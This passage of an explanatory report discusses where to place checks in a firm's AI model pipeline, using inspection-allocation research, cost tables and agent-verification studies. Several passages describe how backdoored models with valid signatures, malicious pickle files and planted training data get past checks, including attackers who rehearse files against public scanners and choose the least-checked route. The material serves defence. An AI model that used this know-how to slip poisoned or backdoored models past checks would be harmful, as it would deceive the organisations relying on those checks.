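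They recommend moving the warning to the point of use. Many libraries download models through the same few functions, so a warning or a compulsory approval in those functions would cover a large number of projects. A firm can also block its computers from downloading models from anywhere but its own registry. This is harder to bypass, because a developer in a hurry can easily replace a library function but usually can't change the company's network rules.

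### Faults that every check misses

Suppose the firm closes every route except the normal release. The first row of its table has three "yes" entries, but a backdoored SafeTensors model with a valid signature will still get through unless a tester happens to type the trigger.

This is a *shared blind spot*, a fault that all the checks on a route miss. It needs a different remedy from an uncovered route. Sending more models through the same three checks won't find the backdoor, and a better backdoor test won't help with a model that a developer downloads directly. To look for blind spots, the firm needs a second table with a row for each kind of fault (such as hidden code, forged files, backdoors, lost refusals and leaked passwords) instead of each route. A row with no check that can detect the fault is a known blind spot. Rows where the only check has a low detection rate are almost as suspect.

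### Safeguards as slices of cheese

Safety specialists often describe layers of protection with a comparison from *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article about accidents in medicine. Each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. One hole rarely causes an accident, because the next slice usually covers it. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. The holes continually open, close and move.

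Some holes last only moments, as when a tired employee skips a step. Others come from what Reason calls *latent conditions*, such as understaffing, alarms that nobody trusts, or procedures that can't work in practice. These can exist for years before they contribute to an accident. It is hard to predict who will make which mistake on a given day, so Reason advises organisations to find and repair lasting holes, such as the server that skips its signature check to save time, before they contribute to an accident.

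The Swiss cheese model correctly shows that no single safeguard has to be perfect, and that an investigation shouldn't stop at the last person who made a mistake. It is less helpful for explaining why the holes line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes them as opening and closing at random and aligning by chance. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) reviews criticisms of the model, including the safety researcher Leveson's objection that it assumes the barriers are independent.

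Assuming that checks fail independently can greatly understate how many bad items get through. If three checks each miss 10% of bad items and their errors are independent, only 0.1% get past all three. But if 5% of bad items share a feature that defeats every check, such as a new file format that none of them can read, then about 5% get past all three, fifty times as many, even though each check still misses 10% overall. A fourth check that can't read the format either would barely reduce this.

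Several checks can fail together for organisational as well as technical reasons. A firm might run all its checks on one computer and let items through whenever that computer fails. One administrator may have the power to switch off every check, or a launch date may lead three teams to shorten their tests in the same week. An attacker can also look for a gap deliberately, by testing a malicious file privately against the public scanners and uploading it only once it passes all of them.

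Reason's own work is less open to Leveson's objection than the popular cheese picture is, because it allows for one problem, such as understaffing, to weaken several safeguards at once. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a diagram Reason published in 1993, in which a separate arrow runs directly from management decisions to the defences. He added the arrow after studying accidents in which nobody at the scene had made a mistake. The cheese picture, which is simpler and became far more popular, leaves it out.

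Other critics complain that the model is too general to show where the holes in a particular system are. Larouzee and Le Coze defend it as a way for people with different training to discuss accidents together, and Reason said he never intended it as a scientific theory that an experiment could refute. That is a reasonable defence of the model as a teaching aid, but a firm still needs another method to find out how large its holes are.

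### Planting known faults

The most direct method is to plant items with known faults and count how many the checks catch. The items have to be harmless. For example, the firm could make a pickle file that calls the operating system as an attack would but only writes "test" to a log, or add invented passwords to a few support conversations. Somebody has to keep a list of the planted items and remove every one afterwards, and the reviewers shouldn't know which items were planted.

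Suppose the firm plants 60 items and the checks catch all of them. If the true miss rate is *m* and the items are independent, the chance of this is

(1 − *m*)^60

If the checks miss 5% of items, the chance that they catch all 60 is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, and it is lower still if they miss more. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 5%. For a test without misses, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of items, so the firm would need about 300 items to bring it down to 1%. If the checks miss even one of the 60, the bound rises to nearly 8%.

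The result applies only to faults like those the firm planted. If the 60 items consist of ten each of six kinds, the test gives a much looser bound for any one kind. Catching all ten of a kind leaves an upper bound of about 26% on its miss rate. The test gives no bound for a kind of attack that nobody thought to plant. The web-request filters described earlier had the same problem with an attack family missing from their training data.

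The firm should plant the items at the start of each route, by having somebody fetch a test model to a laptop, add a test adapter to a running model or send a test file through as an urgent fix. Feeding them directly to the scanner would show how good the scanner is, but not whether a developer's download ever reaches it. The firm needs only one item to expose a route that never has a check, but it needs more if people skip the check only now and then. It can test for occasional skipping during a rehearsed emergency, when staff are under pressure to take shortcuts.

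### Estimating what two searches missed

Planting shows how well a firm finds faults it already knows about. To estimate how many real faults remain, the firm can compare two separate searches. Suppose two teams look for unapproved models on the firm's computers. Team A checks the network logs for downloads and finds 40 models. Team B searches the disks for model files and finds 30. Twenty models are on both lists.

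| | Team B found it | Team B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Team A found it | 20 | 20 |
| Team A missed it | 10 | Unknown |

Team B found 20 of Team A's 40 models, which suggests that it finds about half of all unapproved models. Since it found 30 in total, there should be about 60. The general formula multiplies the two totals and divides by the overlap:

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams found 50 different models (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 remain unfound. Chance alone makes this estimate imprecise. With an overlap of 15, the formula would give a total of 80 models and leave 25 unfound, while an overlap of 24 would give a total of 50 and leave 4 unfound.

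The formula also assumes that the teams' misses are independent. In practice, both teams tend to find the same easy models and miss the same hard ones. Suppose the true number of unapproved models is 100. Fifty are easy to find because they are large and run on servers that are always on. The other 50 are small adapters on laptops that are mostly switched off.

| | Easy models (50) | Hard models (50) | Total |
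|---|---|---|---|
| Team A finds | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Team B finds | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Expected overlap | 36 × 27 / 50 = 19.4 | 4 × 3 / 50 = 0.2 | about 20 |

The teams again find 40 and 30 models with about 20 in common, so the formula gives a total of 60. But there are 100 models, so 50 remain unfound instead of 10. If the teams' misses had been independent across all 100 models, only 12 would have been found by both teams. The easy models raised the overlap and made both searches look more thorough than they were.

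Correlated misses therefore make the estimate too low, so the firm should treat the 10 as closer to a minimum than a best guess. The estimate can also be too high. If Team A had concentrated on servers and Team B on laptops, their lists would have overlapped little even if both teams had been thorough, and the formula would have overestimated the total.

The firm can test for correlated misses by hiding a few harmless adapters on laptops before the teams begin. If both teams overlook eight of ten, they have probably missed many real adapters too, whatever the formula gives. The firm can also sort the models by type and estimate each type separately. In the example, this would work well for the easy models but not for the hard ones. With an expected overlap of 0.2, the two lists of hard models would usually share no entries, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

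## Choosing where to place checks when effort is limited

A firm that has found the gaps in its checks usually lacks the resources to close all of them, so it must choose which steps to check. Factories face the same decision when they place inspectors along a production line, and researchers have studied it since the 1960s.

### The factory problem

When a factory builds a product in stages, each stage can introduce a defect, and an inspector can check the product after any stage. *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems* (Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono, 2011) surveys about 60 papers on placing these inspections. It divides the problem into how many inspection stations a line needs and where to put them if the number is fixed.

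The answers depend mainly on four costs, all of which also exist for AI models.

| Cost | In a factory | For the firm in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Staff, equipment and time for every item, good or bad | Computing and reviewers for every test |
| Repair | Finding the defect and fixing it, often after taking the product apart | Finding the cause and training or quantizing again |
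| Wasted later work | Everything done to a product after the defect that ruined it | Fine-tuning a model that the firm then has to discard |
| Escaped faults | Returns, repairs at the customer's site, lost sales | Wrong refunds, leaked data, lost customers |

*A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning* (Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2018) describes two basic strategies for inspecting products in a factory. The factory can inspect after every stage, which keeps repairs and wasted work low but means paying for many inspections. Or it can inspect only finished products, which is cheaper until a defect from the first stage turns up and the factory has to repeat every stage. The cheapest plan may lie anywhere between the two.

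Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, let both the places and the share of items inspected at each place vary, and found that the cheapest plan lies at an extreme. Trippi (1968), in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, explains that this means the factory should inspect either every item or none at each point. If each inspection costs the same and prevents the same loss on average, then either all of them are worth their price or none is. White (1966), in *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, reached the same result, under certain conditions, for lines where the factory replaces defective items. The result concerns only the cost of stopping defects. Inspections also show how often a stage goes wrong, so a small random sample can still be worth taking where the rule would otherwise call for none.

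Many of these models assume that inspectors never make mistakes, which Rezaei-Malek and colleagues call unrealistic. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (Eppen and Hurst, 1974) drops that assumption. Its model is closer to the situation in AI, where every check misses something.

### An example with three checks

Suppose the firm in the running example can check its model at intake (after the download), after fine-tuning and after quantization. The figures below are invented, and dollar amounts are in thousands.

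| Step | New faults per release | Cost of a check after this step | Cost of repairing a fault found there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | 5% | 10 | 20 |
| Quantization | 10% | 10 | 25 |

Each check finds 80% of the faults present, including those from earlier steps, and is just as likely to find a fault that an earlier check missed. A fault that reaches customers costs 1,000. Repairs cost more at later steps because the firm has to redo more work. If it finds a bad download at intake, it only has to download another model, but if it finds the fault after quantization, it also has to fine-tune and quantize the replacement.

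Without any checks, the firm can expect 0.17 faults per release (2% + 5% + 10%), which cost 170 on average. If it checks only after quantization, the expected cost is

10 + 0.17 × 0.8 × 25 + 0.17 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 10 + 3.4 + 34 = 47.4

Adding the intake check cuts the 2% from that step by four fifths, to 0.4%. This lowers the total reaching the last check from 17% to 15.4%. The table gives the expected cost of all eight plans.

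| Checks | Cost of checks | Repairs | Escaped faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Intake | 2 | 0.0 | 154 | 156.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 1.1 | 114 | 125.1 |
| Intake and fine-tuning | 12 | 0.9 | 110.8 | 123.7 |
| Quantization | 10 | 3.4 | 34 | 47.4 |
| Intake and quantization | 12 | 3.1 | 30.8 | **45.9** |
| Fine-tuning and quantization | 20 | 3.4 | 22.8 | 46.2 |
| All three | 22 | 3.1 | 22.2 | 47.3 |

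The cheapest plan is to check at intake and after quantization, but all four plans that include a check after quantization cost nearly the same. Every plan without that check costs more than 120, because no earlier check can find the faults that quantization adds. Those faults alone would cost the firm 100 even if its earlier checks were perfect and free.

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) makes the same distinction for chains of *AI agents*, language models that each carry out one part of a larger task. Checking an agent's input reduces only the errors that come from that input, so even a perfect check has limited value if the agent makes most of the errors itself.

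### Working backwards from the last step

Eight plans are easy to compare by hand, but each additional place for a check doubles the number, so a line with 21 stages has more than two million. Researchers therefore often use *dynamic programming*, in which they make the decisions one at a time, starting with the last. It was the most common method in the survey by Shetwan and colleagues, used in 29% of the papers.

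The method works because earlier steps affect the decision at a later step only through the number of faults that reach it. The firm can therefore calculate the cost of a fault from each step onwards without knowing which checks came before.

1. **After quantization.** A fault that nobody looks for here costs 1,000. If the firm checks, it repairs 80% of the faults for 25 each and lets 20% escape, so a fault costs 220 on average (0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 1,000). The check saves 780 per fault and costs 10, so it is worthwhile if there are more than 1.3 faults per 100 releases. Quantization alone adds ten.
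2. **After fine-tuning.** A fault that goes on from here now costs 220. Repairing it on the spot costs 20, which saves 200. Since the check finds 80% of faults, it saves 160 per fault present and costs 10. It is worthwhile if more than 6.25% of releases have a fault at this point.
3. **At intake.** If the firm skips the intake check, 7% of releases have a fault after fine-tuning, so the second check is worthwhile and the total is 46.2. If the firm checks at intake, the share is 5.4%, the second check is no longer worthwhile, and the total is 45.9.

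All three steps use the same rule. The saving from a check, before its own price, is

faults present × detection rate × (cost of letting a fault go on − cost of repairing it now)

An early check therefore makes the next one less valuable, so the firm has to judge the two together. Eppen and Hurst found that each stage usually has a threshold, like the 6.25% above, and that inspection is worthwhile only on one side of it. They also found exceptions, so a firm with a more complicated path should calculate the costs instead of assuming a single threshold.

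If each of the eight steps in the running example has either one check or none, there are at most 256 possible plans. A computer can compare them all in a moment, so the hard part for the firm is finding realistic numbers for the comparison.

### Changing one assumption at a time

If an escaped fault costs 5,000 instead of 1,000, the firm should use all three checks. The total cost is then 135.9, compared with 183.4 for the last check alone. The check after fine-tuning, which wasn't worthwhile at 1,000, now saves 43 for a cost of 10. With the intake check in place, it becomes worthwhile once an escaped fault costs more than about 1,160.

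Correlated misses have the opposite effect. Suppose that any fault one check misses also gets past every later check. An intake check then finds only faults that the last check would also have found, so the same number escape. The firm gains only a cheaper repair, at 1 instead of 25, which saves an average of 0.4 per release, while the check costs 2. The last check alone is now the cheapest plan at 47.4, and adding the intake check raises the total to 49.0.

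Real checks will usually fall between these two cases. With the original costs, the intake check is worth doing if the last check would miss more than about one in ten of the faults the intake check finds. The firm can measure this by testing the last check on planted faults that the intake check is known to catch.

The example also leaves out false alarms. Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, assume that a false alarm costs as much as a real fault, because most of the expense is in looking for the cause. If the check after fine-tuning wrongly flagged 5% of good releases, and each investigation cost 20, false alarms would add nearly 1 to the cost of that check. Checking after both fine-tuning and quantization would then cost almost as much as checking after quantization alone.

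### A factory that tried it

Chevalier and Wein applied such a model to a Hewlett-Packard factory that made about 50 types of circuit board. The factory tested every board three times, first measuring individual components, then running the board under simulated working conditions, and finally testing the finished product. Inspection made up about half of the manufacturing cost, and the managers suspected they were testing too much.

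The model recommended dropping tests for all three board types that Chevalier and Wein examined.

| Board type | Tests to keep | Estimated saving in inspection costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and third | 20% |
| 2 | Second only | 23% |
| 3 | Second and third | 6.5% |

These costs include repairs and the faults that reach customers. The best plan differed for each type, so a firm that uses several AI models probably shouldn't use the same plan for all of them. The best plan for the second type even left out the final test, which looks indispensable in the invented example. A final check is worth its cost only if enough faults reach it and it finds enough of them.

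Before deciding where to place a check, a firm should make sure that the check can find the fault. For all four inductors in a sample of 79 components, the measurement error varied more than the components did, so the test couldn't tell good inductors from bad ones wherever it was placed. Of all the components that failed the first test, about 55% were good.

The savings are model estimates based on weak inputs. The factory had only ever used one inspection plan, so Chevalier and Wein had to guess how the error rates would change under another. Although they collected a lot of data, they couldn't estimate the inputs well enough to derive the best policy, so they settled for a simpler one.

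### How often to check a long chain of steps

An AI agent may carry out hundreds of steps, and checking each one can cost more than the work itself. *Sherlock* (2025) reports that verification can multiply the cost of a task by up to 28.9 on an instruction-following benchmark and up to 53.2 on a coding benchmark. Its method therefore places checks at the steps where an error is most likely to spoil the result. The agent continues while a check runs and returns to an earlier state if the check finds an error.

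*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers a simpler policy, in which a perfect check runs after every *k* steps and the agent repeats the whole segment if the check fails. If each step goes wrong independently with probability *e*, a segment succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)^*k*. Let one step cost 1 and a check cost *c*. The average cost per successfully completed step is then

(*k* + *c*) / (*k* × (1 − *e*)^*k*)

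Suppose 1% of an agent's steps go wrong and a check takes as much work as four steps. If the agent checks after every step, each completed step takes the work of 5.05 steps, most of it for checks. If it checks after every 100 steps, each completed step takes the work of 2.84, because nearly two thirds of the 100-step segments fail and the agent has to repeat them. Checking every 18 steps takes the least work, 1.46 steps per completed step. If steps fail more often, the agent should check more often.

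This calculation assumes that repeating the work is possible. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested a chain of report-writing agents whose material contained deliberately planted wrong numbers. A program checked the numbers at each handoff between agents in one version, and the same program checked them only at the end in another.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handover |
|---|---|---|---|
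| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without invented facts | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality of the report (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The paper concludes that the timing of a check matters more than the method. However, the final check could only detect errors, because no agent came after it to correct them. The experiment therefore compares early checks that lead to a correction with a late check that doesn't. It shows that a late check is nearly worthless if nobody can act on the result, but not how well a final check would work if the firm sent faulty reports back.

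The early checks also lowered the quality rating of some reports. In about a third of the cases where the checks caught an error, the program removed the wrong number but the next agent failed to insert the right one, which left a gap in the report.

### Finding the step that caused a fault

A final test may show that a model is faulty but not why. If the firm can't find the cause, the same fault will return in the next release. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, examines how far back one can trace a fault when only the end result is tested.

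Suppose engineers at a factory want to know whether its first machine is damaging products. They can compare final test results from days when the machine may have been faulty with results from other days. But each later step makes the difference harder to detect, because it spoils some good products and accidentally corrects some bad ones. If a step spoils 5% of good products and corrects 5% of bad ones, Emadi's measure of how easily one can tell the two groups apart falls to about 81% of its previous value. After ten such steps, it is only 12% of its original value, and the engineers need about eight times as many test results to notice the difference as they would without those steps.

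The *critical horizon* is Emadi's term for the greatest distance over which one can still trace a fault. It equals log(n × s) / log(1/r), where n is the number of final test results, s is the strength of the trace where the fault arose, and r is the share of the trace that survives each step.

Take a production process with 50 stages, 10,000 final test results and a trace of strength 0.2. If 85% of the trace survives each stage, the horizon is

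ln(10,000 × 0.2) / ln(1/0.85) = 7.60 / 0.163 ≈ 47 stages

The factory can't reliably trace faults from the first few stages, so it needs at least one check along the way. If 90% survives, the horizon is 72 stages, and Emadi concludes that final tests are enough. That is slightly too confident, because the formula gives a limit that no method can exceed, and a particular method may fail to find the cause even within that limit.

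Adding final tests helps little. At 90%, doubling their number extends the horizon by fewer than seven stages. A check in the middle helps much more, because the trace has to survive only until the next check. Emadi shows that checks should be evenly spaced if all steps blur the trace equally. Where steps blur it more, the checks should be closer together. In a simulation with 20 steps and three checks, even spacing lowered the worst error by 40% to 47% compared with other arrangements.

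The result is about tracing faults to their causes. It doesn't show whether a final check can stop a faulty product, or whether a check is worth its price. In the example with three checks, the last one catches 80% of faults wherever they came from. Tracing faults and stopping them can therefore call for different plans, and a firm may want a check after fine-tuning to learn from its mistakes even where the check isn't worthwhile under the cost model.

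A path with eight steps is short, but the firm also has few results to work with. With ten releases instead of 10,000 test results, and the other figures as in the first calculation, the horizon shrinks to about four steps. This number is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much of a trace survives fine-tuning or quantization. Unlike a factory, though, the firm can keep a copy of the model from every step. It then needs to test the stored copies only if the final test fails, to find the first one with the fault.

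### Where the factory model fails for AI

*Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* presents a typical model from the 1960s, which assumes that each stage of a factory produces accidental defects independently and at a known rate. An attacker, however, looks for the step with the weakest checks. Under the cheapest plan in the example, a fault planted in the downloaded model has to pass two checks and escapes 4% of the time, while one planted in the support conversations has to pass only the last check and escapes 20% of the time. Any customer can write a support request, so an attacker would probably choose that route.

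The firm should therefore also compare plans by their weakest route. Adding the check after fine-tuning raises the average cost by only 1.4 and lowers the attacker's chance of success on this route from 20% to 4%. These rates are optimistic, because an attacker can rehearse against any check that is publicly available. Inspecting everything or nothing at a step also becomes dangerous, since an attacker who learns that the firm never checks a step can use it without risk. If the firm can't check everything at a step, it should check a random share.

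Fault rates are also hard to estimate. The Hewlett-Packard factory made between 1,000 and 10,000 boards of each type a year and still couldn't estimate its inputs well. The firm in the running example may release a dozen models a year. Its check after fine-tuning becomes worthwhile if fine-tuning adds faults to just under 6% of releases instead of 5%, but the firm would need about 1,800 releases to estimate a rate near 5% to within one percentage point. It can't take a rate from published studies either, because the measured effects of quantization on refusals differ so much between models and formats.

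The detection rates may change over time. Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, distinguish inspectors whose error rates are known and constant from "erratic" ones. An AI reviewer run as an online service can become erratic whenever its provider replaces the model.

The firm often doesn't need precise numbers. Trippi found that the total cost in his model depended little on where the inspectors were placed. In the example, the four plans with the last check differ in cost by only 1.5, so the firm can choose between them on other grounds. Underestimating the damage from an escaped fault would be a much more expensive mistake. Using all three checks wastes 1.4 if an escape costs 1,000, while leaving out the check after fine-tuning loses 33 if an escape costs 5,000. The third check is worth paying for unless the firm is at least 96% sure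 that the lower figure is right.

The factory model also assumes that a faulty item does no harm until it reaches a customer. That is true of a circuit board with a bad solder joint, but a malicious model file can steal passwords as soon as somebody loads it, and a model in training can attack other computers. Suppose each fault from the download does damage worth 500 inside the firm before the last check. The total cost is then 57.4 with the last check alone and 47.9 with the intake check added. The intake check is now worthwhile even if the last check would catch every fault the intake check catches, because the last check comes too late to prevent this damage.

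Finally, some faults cannot be found or repaired later. Trippi gives the example of a device that a factory can easily test only before closing its casing. Converting a model from pickle to SafeTensors has a similar effect, because the new file no longer contains the malicious code that may have altered the weights. Trippi also distinguishes defects that a factory can repair from those that force it to scrap the product. The firm can repair the damage from a planted message in its training data because retraining an adapter is cheap, but the developer of a large pretrained model might have to repeat months of work. If that repair cost 10,000 instead of the 25 in the example, finding the fault at the end would cost ten times as much as letting it escape, and the developer would be tempted to release the model anyway. The developer should therefore spend more on checking the data before pretraining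 starts.
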